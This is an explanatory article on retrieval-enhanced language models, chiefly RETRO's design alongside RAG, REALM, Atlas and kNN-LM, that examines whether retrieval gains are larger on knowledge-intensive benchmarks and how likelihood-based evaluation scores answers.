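# Retrieval-enhanced language models and their gains on knowledge-intensive and knowledge-light benchmarks

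## What it means for a language model to retrieve text

A retrieval-enhanced language model makes predictions using text fetched from a database at the time of prediction, as well as the text so far. The fetched text might be an encyclopedia article or a web page relevant to the prompt. An ordinary language model has only its prompt and what it learned in training. Groups at Google, Facebook and DeepMind published the best-known early designs between 2020 and 2022, for much the same reasons. Facts stored in a network take up capacity, go out of date and are hard to trace, whereas anyone can read, correct or replace the text in a database.

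### Prediction, parameters and stored facts

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability in light of the tokens before it. The probability of a passage of n tokens is the product of these steps:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

To generate text, a program picks a next token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probabilities now usually come from a transformer, a neural network whose layers let each token take in information from other tokens through an operation called attention.

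The parameters, or weights, are the adjustable numbers inside the network. Small models have about a hundred million of them and large ones have hundreds of billions. During pretraining, the training program runs the model over an enormous body of text, compares each prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller set of examples for one purpose, such as questions paired with answers. The parameters stay fixed at inference, when people use the finished model.

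Perplexity is the usual measure of how well a language model predicts text. It is the exponential of the average loss per token, where the loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Ram, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, found that retrieved text lowered the perplexity of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on Wikipedia articles from 9.9 to 8.8, and that of the 33-billion-parameter version from 6.3 to 6.1. Because perplexity is an average, the same drop could come from a few names and dates becoming much easier to predict or from a slight gain on every word.

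Pretraining stores facts in a model's parameters as a by-product. *REALM* (Guu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "The ___ is the currency of the United Kingdom". The sentence doesn't contain the answer, "pound", so a model that fills the gap correctly must have the fact in its parameters. Facts that a model can produce from its parameters alone are called its parametric knowledge.

Closed-book testing, in which the model sees the question and no other text, can measure parametric knowledge. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, fine-tuned Google's T5 model at several sizes to answer questions this way. A fiftyfold increase in parameters, from 220 million to 11 billion, raised the score on TriviaQA, a set of quiz-league questions, from 29.1 to 50.1. On Natural Questions, which come from real Google searches, the score rose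 only from 25.9 to 32.6.

The network can also store only a limited amount. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random data, which has no patterns to learn, so a model can predict it correctly only from memory. They estimated that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, or about 450 megabytes for a billion parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares this with an earlier estimate of 2 bits per parameter, derived from synthetic facts, and cites a projection that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise everything in Wikidata, a public database of facts. These figures cover only storage, and a model may store a fact but still fail to produce it when a question calls for it.

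### Finding similar text

The alternative is to keep the facts as text outside the network in a datastore, a searchable collection of fixed-length passages called chunks. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) split a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each. They also showed that replacing the datastore with a newer one updates the system's answers without retraining.

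Many systems find a useful chunk among millions by comparing embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network, called the encoder, computes from a piece of text. Training shapes the encoder so that texts with related content receive similar lists. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*. The answer is in a sentence about the actor Sala Baker, who played the "villain" Sauron. A search that matches words has trouble finding this sentence because it doesn't contain "bad guy", but an encoder can give the two phrases similar embeddings.

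Their encoders produce 768 numbers for each text, and the measure of similarity is the dot product: multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. Suppose, for illustration, that two numbers were enough. Let the question have the embedding (0.9, 0.4), the sentence about Baker (0.8, 0.5), and a sentence about the filming locations (0.2, 0.9). The question's dot product with the Baker sentence is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.92. With the other sentence it is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.54. The search returns the sentence about Baker. (Some systems measure the distance between embeddings instead, and then the smallest value wins.)

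A chunk's embedding does not depend on the question, so the encoder can embed the whole datastore in advance. The stored embeddings and a data structure for searching them quickly form the index. At query time, the encoder embeds only the question.

Text that is similar to a query is not always useful. On Natural Questions, the embedding-based retriever of Karpukhin and colleagues put a passage containing the answer among its top 20 results for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25, a standard word-matching formula. Even the embedding-based retriever therefore found no such passage for about a fifth of the questions. BM25 does better on some tasks. For predicting the next words of Wikipedia articles, Ram and colleagues got better results from it than from any of the three embedding-based retrievers they tried.

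### Where retrieval can enter

Retrieval can be added to a language model during pretraining, during fine-tuning or at inference. *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* (Wang, Ping et al., 2023) classifies earlier systems by this stage, which determines how much training a model has had with retrieved text before evaluation.

At inference, In-Context RALM, the method of Ram and colleagues, puts a retrieved document in front of the prompt and leaves the model unchanged. The model then computes p(xᵢ | [R; x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁]) instead of p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), where R is the document. In the recommended setting, the system searches again after every four tokens, using the latest 32 tokens as its query. For GPT-2 models on five collections of text, this improved perplexity about as much as doubling or tripling the number of parameters. Nearest-neighbour language models also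 work at inference, but they blend two sets of next-token probabilities instead of lengthening the prompt.

**Fine-tuning.** RAG (retrieval-augmented generation), the system of Lewis and colleagues, joins a pretrained retriever to a pretrained text generator and fine-tunes the pair on questions and answers. For a question x it fetches the k most similar chunks, lets the generator compute the probability of an answer y with each chunk z in turn, and takes a weighted sum:

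p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

The weight p(z | x) reflects how similar the chunk is to the question. On Natural Questions, RAG with a 400-million-parameter generator reached an exact-match score (the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer) of 44.5. The closed-book T5, with 11 billion parameters, scored 34.5. RAG answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved chunk contained the correct answer. A system that only copied from the chunks would have scored zero in those cases, so RAG was also using its parametric knowledge.

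REALM, by Guu and colleagues, retrieves chunks from Wikipedia during pretraining, while it learns to fill in blanked-out words. It uses the same weighted sum as RAG, and training adjusts the retriever along with the rest of the model. Training raises a chunk's similarity score if the chunk makes the correct word more probable than the retrieved chunks do on average, and lowers it if the chunk does worse. The retriever therefore learns which chunks are useful without needing labels.

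*Atlas* (Izacard, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) applied a similar scheme to the larger T5. With 11 billion parameters and 64 training examples, Atlas answered 42.4% of Natural Questions correctly, almost 3 points more than PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters and no retrieval. RETRO, DeepMind's 2021 design, also retrieves from the start of training, but its retriever never changes.

### The price of a retriever that learns

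When training changes the encoder, the chunks' positions relative to a new query change too, so every embedding in the index, computed by the old encoder, is out of date. Guu and colleagues call such an index "stale." They ran a second job alongside training that re-embedded all 13 million chunks and rebuilt the index about once every 500 steps, or some 400 times over 200,000 steps of pretraining. With an index 30 times as stale, exact match on the development questions fell from 38.2 to 28.7.

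Izacard and colleagues worked out what the rebuilding costs. Let N be the number of chunks in the index, B the number of examples in a training step, K the number of chunks retrieved for each example, and R the number of steps between rebuilds. With P for the parameter counts of the retriever and the language model, the extra computation as a share of ordinary training is

overhead = (N × P_retriever) / (4 × B × K × P_model × R)

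The factor of 4 accounts for the extra computation needed to update the language model rather than only run it. In Atlas, the retriever had about one twenty-fifth as many parameters as the language model, so the formula simplifies to N / (100 × B × K × R). With 37 million chunks, 64 examples, 20 chunks per example and a rebuild every 1,000 steps, the overhead is about 30%.

The rebuilding is manageable for Wikipedia, but the compute it requires grows in proportion to the datastore. Wang and colleagues, who reproduced RETRO for their comparison, used a datastore of 5.3 billion chunks. With that number in the formula and everything else unchanged, the rebuilding takes about 41 times as much compute as the training. RAG avoids the problem by freezing the chunk encoder and training only the question encoder. In *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, Borgeaud, Mensch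 and colleagues (2021) froze RETRO's entire retriever, so they could compute every embedding once, before training began.

Freezing the retriever seems to lower scores only a little. Izacard and colleagues tested this on Natural Questions with 64 fine-tuning examples. A model that used retrieval only during fine-tuning scored 9.0. A model pretrained with a frozen retriever scored 39.9, and training the retriever as well raised the score to between 40.9 and 45.0, depending on the training objective. With 1,024 examples, the frozen retriever scored 45.3 and the trained ones 44.9 to 47.1. Most of the benefit apparently came from the language model's practice in using retrieved text. However, the 9.0 came from fine-tuning on very few examples. RAG did well with fine-tuning alone, but it used tens of thousands of questions and a retriever already trained on labelled passages.

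### The missing-fact hypothesis

Borgeaud and colleagues attribute the benefit of extra parameters to more computation and more memorisation of the training text. Retrieval is meant to separate the two by adding a lot of memory but very little computation. If it adds facts, it should help a lot on tasks where the model lacks a fact it needs, and only a little on other tasks.

The claim is that the retrieval gain, which is the score with retrieval minus the comparison model's score, will be large on knowledge-intensive tasks and small on knowledge-light ones. A task is knowledge-intensive if its answer depends on facts that the prompt does not supply. A model can do a knowledge-light task from the prompt with general skill in language or reasoning. Lewis and colleagues define "knowledge-intensive" more narrowly, as tasks that people could not reasonably be expected to do without an outside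 source.

The same contrast appears within a single sentence. In "The pound is the currency of the UK", grammar is enough to predict "of", but predicting "pound" requires a fact. Guu and colleagues built REALM around this difference by blanking out mainly names and dates. Exact match was 38.2, against 32.3 when they blanked out tokens at random. In one of their examples, the missing word is "Fermat" in a statement that 3 is a Fermat prime. BERT, a model without retrieval, assigned the word a probability of about one in a hundred trillion. REALM assigned it 0.129 after retrieving chunks that included one about the Fermat prime 257.

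Lewis and colleagues saw something similar when RAG wrote a quiz clue naming two Ernest Hemingway novels. One chunk had most of the weight at the first distinctive word of each title. The weights then evened out, since the generator could finish a famous title from its own parameters.

What counts as missing depends on the model. *NanoKnow* (2026) reports that, in a family of small models, larger models had higher closed-book accuracy and gained relatively less from a passage containing the answer. Information can also be missing even if it was in the training text. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, filled one datastore with new text and another with text from the model's own pretraining. For models of 728 million to 3 billion parameters, the pretraining text gave 72 to 92% of the improvement in the perplexity of correct answers that the new text gave. Training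 on the text had evidently not made its information fully available to the models when they answered.

Retrieved text may also help in ways that have little to do with facts. When Borgeaud and colleagues announced RETRO, they showed two samples of its output. In one, the task was to continue the digits of pi. The ordinary model got two digits right, whereas RETRO retrieved the missing digits from its datastore and continued correctly. In the other, about beavers, the ordinary model moved on to frogs and golden retrievers, while RETRO stayed with beavers. Here the retrieved text may have helped as much by supplying a subject as by supplying facts about it.

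In 2023, Wang and colleagues compared RETRO with an ordinary language model that had the same decoder design, training text and number of training steps. They reported that, as the hypothesis predicts, RETRO's gains over this baseline were larger on BoolQ and HellaSwag, which they class as knowledge-intensive, than on seven other benchmarks. Their scores for individual tasks and model sizes are more mixed, as are the results of later studies.

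## How RETRO finds and reads chunks

DeepMind released neither the code nor the trained models for RETRO, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description. RETRO divides text into chunks of 64 tokens. After each chunk, a search outside the model finds similar chunks in the datastore, and the model uses them to predict the next 64 tokens. A small extra network processes the retrieved text, and a special attention layer feeds the result into an otherwise ordinary language model.

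### The datastore

Each entry in the datastore has a key, used for searching, and a value, the text the model will use. The value consists of a 64-token chunk, N, and its continuation, F, which is the next 64 tokens in the original document. The key is an embedding of N alone. To compute it, Borgeaud and colleagues ran N through BERT, which produces one list of numbers for each token, and averaged these lists into one. They used Google's pretrained BERT without changing its weights.

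The datastore includes each neighbour's continuation because the model has to predict what comes next. Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann (2025), in *Studying the Role of Input-Neighbor Overlap in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Training Efficiency*, explain that if the neighbour N resembles the chunk the model has just processed, its continuation F will probably resemble the next chunk. In an extreme case from DeepMind's samples, the prompt is the opening of *Hamlet*, and its two nearest neighbours are differently formatted copies of the same scene. Their continuations contain the next lines of the play, which RETRO reproduces. Without retrieval, the same model makes up a scene in which Francisco keeps repeating "Approach me not".

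Borgeaud and colleagues measured what each half of the value contributes, using a model with 247 million parameters and C4, a collection of web text. They scored the model in bits per byte, a measure related to perplexity that does not depend on how a model divides text into tokens. Lower scores are better. The model scored 0.987 without retrieval, 0.950 with only the neighbours (N), 0.895 with only the continuations (F) and 0.822 with both. The continuations alone gave 56% of the full improvement and the neighbours alone gave 22%. Using both improved the score by more than the two separate improvements combined, perhaps because the model can compare N with the text it has just processed to determine how much weight to give F.

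### The search

To find neighbours for a chunk C, the system embeds C with the same BERT model and looks for the keys at the smallest squared distance, known as the squared L2 distance:

d(C, N) = ‖BERT(C) − BERT(N)‖²

This distance is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers in the two lists. In the earlier example about *The Lord of the Rings*, the question had the embedding (0.9, 0.4). Its squared distance from the sentence about Sala Baker, at (0.8, 0.5), is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. Its squared distance from the sentence about filming locations, at (0.2, 0.9), is 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74. The search again returns the sentence about Baker because it is closer.

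Comparing C with every key would take too long, so the search is approximate. Wang and colleagues used a library called Faiss, which sorts the keys into clusters in advance. Their 5.3 billion chunks were divided among about 4.2 million clusters, or roughly 1,300 chunks per cluster, and the search examines only the clusters closest to the query. It can miss a near neighbour in a cluster it doesn't examine, but it takes an average of 4 milliseconds per query when many queries run together and about a tenth of a second for a single query. Borgeaud and colleagues used a different library and report 10 milliseconds for a datastore of 2 trillion tokens.

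BERT's averaged embeddings find related text, even though BERT wasn't trained for this kind of search. When Borgeaud and colleagues searched only Wikipedia, the neighbours tended to come from articles two or three links away from the article containing the query chunk, while two random articles are more than five links apart.

A ten-millisecond search is fast enough for generating text, since one search serves 64 tokens, but too slow for training. With BERT frozen, the neighbours of a training chunk never change, so Borgeaud and colleagues ran all the searches beforehand and saved the results with the training data. The documentation for NVIDIA's *RETRO Model*, a public implementation, describes the same process, in which the corpus is cut into non-overlapping chunks, the index is built, and the neighbours of every training chunk are looked up and saved before training starts.

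This preparation takes much less compute than the training. For *InstructRetro*, Wang, Ping and colleagues (2024) built a datastore of 1.2 trillion tokens, or 19 billion chunks. Embedding it took about 3,054 GPU hours. Adding the embeddings to the index took 192 CPU hours, and looking up the neighbours for 100 billion training tokens took another 1,736 CPU hours. Training their largest model on those 100 billion tokens took 69,995 GPU hours, so the embedding added less than 5% to the GPU time.

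During training, Borgeaud and colleagues discard all neighbours from the same document as the training sequence. The datastore contains the training text itself, so without this filter the nearest neighbour of a training chunk would normally be the chunk itself. Its continuation would be the text the model has to predict, and the model could learn simply to copy it. A copy of the passage in another document can still be retrieved.

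### Why a chunk cannot use its own neighbours

Let a sequence X consist of l chunks, C₁ to Cₗ, with m tokens each, and let Ret(Cᵤ) stand for the neighbours of chunk u together with their continuations. The token in place i of chunk u has the position t = (u − 1)m + i in the whole sequence. RETRO's log-likelihood for the sequence is then

L(X) = Σᵤ Σᵢ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, Ret(C₁), …, Ret(Cᵤ₋₁))

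where u runs from 1 to l and i from 1 to m. This is the logarithm of the ordinary product of next-token probabilities, except that each probability now also depends on the retrieved text.

When RETRO predicts tokens in chunk Cᵤ, it uses only text retrieved for chunks up to u − 1, because the query for Ret(Cᵤ) is the whole of Cᵤ. Suppose the model is predicting the tenth token of a 64-token chunk. The chunk's neighbours are passages similar to all 64 tokens, including the 55 the model has yet to predict, so they could reveal the answer. During generation, those 55 tokens do not exist yet, so the search would be impossible.

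With this restriction, RETRO works the same way in training and in use. It generates a chunk one token at a time, searches for new neighbours at the end of the chunk, and goes on to the next. Each token's probability depends only on information available at that point, so RETRO's perplexity is directly comparable with an ordinary model's.

### The neighbour encoder

The text of the neighbours goes first to the neighbour encoder, a small transformer that, unlike BERT, is adjusted during training. It takes a neighbour and its continuation, 128 tokens in all, and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. Because the retrieved text is already complete, the encoder can use the tokens both before and after a given token to compute its vector. The main model must not use later tokens, since it has to predict them.

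The encoder processes each neighbour separately. It also receives the vectors that the main model has computed for the chunk behind the search. Writing Hᵤ for these vectors, the encoding of neighbour j of chunk u is

Eᵤʲ = Encoder(Ret(Cᵤ)ʲ, Hᵤ)

The same passage can therefore have different encodings for different chunks, which lets the encoder bring out what is relevant to each. When Borgeaud and colleagues removed this dependence on the chunk, the score on C4 worsened only slightly, from 0.822 to 0.829 bits per byte. Increasing the encoder from two layers to six made even less difference, improving the score to 0.821 but making training 20% longer.

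### Chunked cross-attention

The main model is a decoder, a transformer in which each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. An ordinary decoder layer has two steps. Self-attention (ATTN) moves information between positions in the sequence, and a feed-forward network (FFW) then transforms the vector at each position separately. In some layers, RETRO inserts chunked cross-attention (CCA) between these steps:

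- Ordinary layer: FFW(ATTN(H))
- Retrieval layer: FFW(CCA(ATTN(H), E))

H contains the vectors for all positions in the sequence, and E the encoded neighbours.

Cross-attention works much like self-attention, but the information comes from another text. Let h be the vector at one position, and let Y be a matrix with one row for each token of the encoded neighbours. In its simplest form, the operation is

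CA(h, Y) = softmax(Y K Qᵀ h) Y V

Q, K and V are matrices of trained parameters. The product Y K Qᵀ h gives each neighbour token a score for its relevance to h. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, with each weight proportional to e raised to the score. Each row of Y V contains what one neighbour token can contribute, and the layer adds the weighted average of these rows to h. Suppose one neighbour token has a score of 3 and nine others have a score of 0. Since e³ is about 20.1, the first token has a weight of 20.1/29.1, or 0.69, and each of the others has a weight of 0.034.

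The cross-attention is "chunked" because a position's place in the sequence determines which neighbours it can use:

CCA(H, E)ₚ = CA(hₚ, Eᵤ) for p = um, um + 1, …, um + m − 1

Eᵤ contains all the neighbours of chunk u, and a single softmax distributes the attention weight over all their tokens. The layer can therefore give most of the weight to a useful neighbour and very little to a useless one. It leaves h unchanged at the first m − 1 positions of the sequence, because they have no earlier chunk to draw on.

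The range begins at um, the last position of chunk u, because the output at each position predicts the following token. At position um, chunk u is complete, so its neighbours are available, and the token to predict is the first one of chunk u + 1. If the range began at um + 1, the first position of the next chunk, the model would predict the first token of every chunk without the newest neighbours.

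Cross-attention also accounts for word order. RETRO treats a neighbour as starting at the same position as the chunk that matched it, so the neighbour's continuation lines up with the next chunk. Removing this positional information worsened the score on C4 from 0.822 to 0.826 (lower is better).

Adding cross-attention layers doesn't necessarily help. RETRO's smallest model has 12 layers and uses cross-attention in layers 6, 9 and 12. A version with cross-attention only in layer 6 did nearly as well, scoring 0.823 (lower is better), while a version with it in every layer did worse, scoring 0.860.

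### A twelve-token example

Borgeaud and colleagues illustrate the design with a 12-token sequence split into three chunks of four. Each chunk has two neighbours of five tokens each, so a position that uses them spreads its attention over ten encoded tokens.

| Position | In chunk | Predicts token | Direct access to neighbours of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 1 | 2–4 | no chunk |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | chunk 1 |
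| 5–7 | 2 | 6–8 | chunk 1 |
| 8 | 2 | 9 | chunk 2 |
| 9–11 | 3 | 10–12 | chunk 2 |
| 12 | 3 | 13, if the text goes on | chunk 3 |

The model therefore uses the neighbours of chunk 1 to predict all four tokens of chunk 2 (tokens 5 to 8), and the neighbours of chunk 2 to predict all four tokens of chunk 3. It predicts the tokens of chunk 1 without any retrieved neighbours.

Position 9 has no direct access to the neighbours of chunk 1, but it can get information from them indirectly. Positions 4 to 7 take in that information, and self-attention in later layers lets position 9 use it. Information from any neighbour can reach the rest of the sequence this way, without the model comparing every position with every neighbour.

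### The real sizes

RETRO trains on sequences of 2,048 tokens, each split into 32 chunks of 64. For each chunk, it retrieves two neighbours of 128 tokens each, including their continuations. The retrieved text for a sequence totals 8,192 tokens, four times the sequence's length, but a position attends directly to only 256 of them. If every position attended to all the retrieved text, the cross-attention would need about 32 times as many comparisons.

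Training seems to work best with two neighbours. The score on C4 was 0.822 bits per byte with two, 0.858 with one, and 0.847 with four, which also took much more computation. A model trained with two neighbours can use more afterwards.

The training text and the datastore came from MassiveText, DeepMind's collection of web pages, books, news, Wikipedia articles and computer code. It has more than 5 trillion tokens in ten languages. The models trained on about 419 billion tokens and retrieved from a datastore of 600 billion. For evaluation, Borgeaud and colleagues enlarged the datastore to 1.75 trillion tokens without training the models further. It then held 4% of the books in MassiveText and all of the other text.

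The encoder and cross-attention layers add 30% to the parameters of the smallest model, from 132 million to 172 million, and 8% to those of the largest, from 7.0 billion to 7.5 billion. In the reproduction by Wang and colleagues, they also increased the GPU hours needed for training, by 26% over the matched baseline at the smallest size and by 12% at 1.5 billion parameters. An ordinary model trained for the same number of steps therefore uses less computation, in addition to lacking retrieval.

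### Why the datastore holds chunks

Earlier systems stored text token by token. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, introduced the nearest-neighbour language model, or kNN-LM. Its datastore has an entry for every token. The key is a vector of 1,024 numbers that a language model computes from the text before the token, and the value is the token itself. At each step, the system retrieves the 1,024 entries with the most similar keys and gives more probability to tokens whose keys are closer. It then mixes these probabilities with the model's own:

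p(y | x) = λ p_kNN(y | x) + (1 − λ) p_LM(y | x)

Here x is the text so far, y is a possible next token, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the influence of the datastore.

This approach requires a lot of storage. At 4 bytes per number, each key takes 4,096 bytes, far more than the token it stands for. Borgeaud and colleagues put the total for the 4 billion tokens of Wikipedia at 15 terabytes. RETRO needs 215 gigabytes for the same text, about one-seventieth as much, mainly because it stores one entry per chunk and there are only about 60 million chunks. Each entry is only slightly smaller than an entry for a token.

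Storing chunks instead of tokens saves more space as the datastore grows. RETRO needs 93 terabytes for MassiveText, whereas storing 4,096 bytes for each of the 1.75 trillion tokens in the evaluation datastore would take about 7,000 terabytes. Compression helps both methods. Khandelwal and colleagues reduced their keys to 64 bytes for searching, and Wang and colleagues reduced theirs to 8, but a datastore of tokens still has 64 times as many entries as a datastore of chunks and requires a search for every token instead of one for every 64.

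RETRO's chunks are a coarser unit than the one kNN-LM retrieves, but they gave predictions at least as good in a test by Borgeaud and colleagues. The test used WikiText-103, a benchmark of Wikipedia articles, and both methods started from the same ordinary model and used Wikipedia as the datastore. The ordinary model had a perplexity of 22.96, which kNN-LM lowered to 19.54 and RETRO to 18.97. The comparison slightly favours RETRO because its new layers were trained on the benchmark's training text, while kNN-LM involves no extra training.

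### Converting an existing model

Borgeaud and colleagues also converted ordinary trained language models into RETRO models by adding a neighbour encoder and cross-attention layers. They froze the original weights and trained only the new ones, which make up less than 10% of the total in the largest model. This took 6 million sequences, or 3% of the number used in the original training. The converted models soon outperformed the ordinary ones and came close to RETRO models trained from scratch.

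Freezing the original weights also keeps the old model intact, so the converted model gives exactly the same predictions as before when the new layers are switched off. When Borgeaud and colleagues let all the weights change, performance without retrieval got worse, and they consistently found that freezing worked better.

Wang and colleagues (2024) came to the opposite conclusion. In a trial with a model of 823 million parameters, training all the weights gave lower perplexity than freezing the original ones. They then converted a model with 43 billion parameters into a RETRO model with 48 billion, training all of its weights on 100 billion more tokens. This took 31% more GPU hours than ordinary training on the same tokens. Their conclusion may be compatible with that of Borgeaud and colleagues, who used about an eighth as many tokens, which gave the original weights less time to adapt to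 the new layers. Borgeaud and colleagues also wanted to preserve performance without retrieval, which freezing guarantees.

The new layers start with random weights, so they don't help at first. Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann converted a model with 345 million parameters and found that it needed about 4,000 training steps, or half a million sequences, before it made good use of its neighbours. Even then, it did so only when the neighbours shared enough words with the input.

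### What the design cannot do

RETRO predicts the first chunk without retrieved text. In a long document this affects only 64 tokens, but a short question may fit inside the first chunk, and then RETRO would answer it without retrieval. Wang and colleagues solved this by adding filler tokens to the left of the prompt so that the prompt ends where a chunk ends. The answer then begins a new chunk, and the model can use the prompt's neighbours to predict it. For longer prompts, the padding also ensures that the query contains the most recent text. Borgeaud and colleagues had used a similar arrangement when they fine-tuned RETRO to answer questions. NVIDIA's implementation instead treats the prompt as one chunk, whatever its length, and the answer as another.

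Another limitation is that the query is always the latest chunk of text, even when that chunk lacks the information needed to find relevant passages. Suppose an article names a scientist in its first paragraph and turns to her place of birth several paragraphs later. If the latest 64 tokens refer to her only as "she", the search may return passages about other people, even though the main model can still draw on the first paragraph through self-attention.

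The neighbours also become less relevant over the course of a chunk. When the model predicts the last token of a chunk, its newest neighbours come from a search on text that ended 63 tokens earlier. Wang and colleagues therefore made the interval between searches adjustable. Searching before every token keeps the neighbours up to date but slows generation, so the researchers recommend short intervals for tasks with brief answers and longer ones for long passages.

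RETRO's usual search finds passages by similarity, so a search for a question could return another question. For their test on Natural Questions, Borgeaud and colleagues instead gave the model 20 passages from Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever, which had been trained to match questions with passages containing the answers.

RETRO's retriever cannot learn to do this because training never changes it. The main model can learn to give little weight to a useless kind of neighbour, but the search will keep returning it. A different search can improve the results. In *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, Doostmohammadi, Norlund and colleagues (2023) trained a RETRO model with about 630 million parameters, using an embedding model designed for sentence similarity in place of BERT. Its perplexity was 14.00 with retrieval switched off and 10.87 with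 it on. When they replaced the embedding search with BM25 word matching, without retraining the model, perplexity fell to 8.95.

The two methods found largely different text. Only 17.6% of BM25's top four neighbours were among the embedding search's top 100. However, BM25 is slow on very large datastores. The study also measured only perplexity, so it is unclear whether the neighbours BM25 found would help with tasks such as answering questions.

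Later designs train the retriever. *Retrieval-Pretrained Transformer* (Rubin and Berant, 2023) keeps chunked cross-attention but trains the retriever to find earlier chunks of a long document that make the next chunk more probable. *UNREAL* (2026) and *Retrieval from Within* (2026) train small additions that let a language model select chunks using its own internal vectors.

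## Which benchmarks need outside knowledge

Any test of the missing-fact hypothesis depends on which tasks count as knowledge-intensive. Wang and colleagues gave that label to only two of their nine benchmarks, BoolQ and HellaSwag. However, BoolQ comes with passages that contain the answers, and researchers usually describe HellaSwag as a test of common sense.

### Where the label came from

Two 2020 papers with several authors in common defined "knowledge-intensive" tasks. Lewis and colleagues limited the term to tasks that people cannot do without an outside source. A few months later, *KILT* (Petroni, Piktus and colleagues, 2020) described them as tasks that require access to a large body of information "even for humans". Both definitions depend on what people can do unaided, so they exclude tasks that need only everyday knowledge, however hard those tasks are for a model.

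The KILT benchmark has eleven datasets, none of which is among the nine that Wang and colleagues used. They cover fact checking, open-domain question answering, slot filling, entity linking and dialogue. In slot filling, the system receives a name and a relation, such as "Albert Einstein" and "educated at", and has to supply the missing item. Dialogue is included because it is difficult to discuss a subject, such as greyhounds, without knowing anything about it.

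Every answer in KILT comes with its provenance, one or more Wikipedia passages containing the evidence for it. The original datasets used different copies of Wikipedia, so Petroni and colleagues searched for each piece of evidence in a single copy from August 2019. They dropped test and development items whose evidence had no close match there, an average of 18% excluding entity linking. The facts behind the remaining items are therefore in the datastore, which is not guaranteed for the nine benchmarks in the RETRO comparison.

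Whether a task is knowledge-intensive depends on what the prompt contains as well as on the questions. SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, supplies a document containing the evidence, whereas in open-domain question answering the system has to find the evidence itself. Lewis and colleagues made MS MARCO an open-domain task by withholding the ten search-engine passages that come with each question and letting their system search Wikipedia instead. Some questions then became almost impossible to answer correctly, such as one about the weather in Volcano, California.

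Later definitions are looser. *CorpusBrain* (2022) still requires access to large external sources but drops the comparison with people. Wang and colleagues say only that retrieving facts "can be helpful in reasoning" for their two knowledge-intensive tasks. This much weaker condition makes the hypothesis harder to test, because if a task counts as knowledge-intensive when retrieval can help with it, a gain from retrieval is unsurprising. For a fair test, researchers have to label the tasks by looking at the items, before they see any scores.

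### Four things a task can require

Under the looser definition, "knowledge" can cover at least four things: specific facts, such as the year a law passed; everyday common sense, such as knowing that people dry themselves after a shower; careful reading of a passage in the prompt; and skill with language and logic, such as working out what a pronoun refers to.

A datastore helps most with questions about specific facts, because a single retrieved sentence can contain the answer. It may also contain some common-sense knowledge, but people seldom write down what everyone knows, and the retriever has to find a situation similar enough to be useful. If the prompt already includes the relevant passage, retrieval can add only background. Retrieved passages can't supply skill with language and logic, although a model trained with retrieval might learn those skills better or worse than one trained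 without it.

Most benchmark items have more than one of these requirements, so the label should depend on which one usually prevents the model from answering correctly.

### How the harness scores an answer

Wang and colleagues ran all nine benchmarks with the LM Evaluation Harness, an open-source program for testing language models. Its developers, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), explain in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* why such tests usually offer a fixed set of answers. A correct answer can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognising those wordings are the models being tested. A fixed set of answers avoids this problem and also suits models fresh from pretraining, which, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), lack the question-and-answer format that exact-match scoring needs.

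The model doesn't write an answer. Instead, the harness attaches each candidate answer to the prompt and uses the model to compute how probable it is as a continuation. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, give the formula. For a prompt x and a candidate aᵢ, whose tokens are aᵢ¹, aᵢ² and so on, the score is

ℓᵢ = Σⱼ log p(aᵢʲ | x, aᵢ¹, …, aᵢʲ⁻¹)

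The candidate with the highest score counts as the model's answer, and accuracy is the percentage of items on which that candidate is correct.

This score tends to favour short answers, because every extra token lowers it. Suppose one ending has four tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, and another has eight tokens, each with a probability of 0.6. The scores are 4 × log 0.5 = −2.77 and 8 × log 0.6 = −4.09, so the short ending wins. Dividing by the number of tokens gives −0.69 and −0.51, and the long ending wins. The harness reports both ordinary accuracy and a length-normalised version. Qian and colleagues divide by the number of characters, and they also test another correction:

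sᵢ = ℓᵢ − log p(aᵢ)

The second term is the log-probability of the candidate without the question. Subtracting it removes the advantage of answers that are probable after any prompt.

When a benchmark scores answers by likelihood, retrieved text can raise accuracy by making the wording of the correct answer more probable, even if it contains no new fact. It can also supply a useful fact without changing accuracy, because an item counts as correct only if the model scores the right candidate as more likely than all the others.

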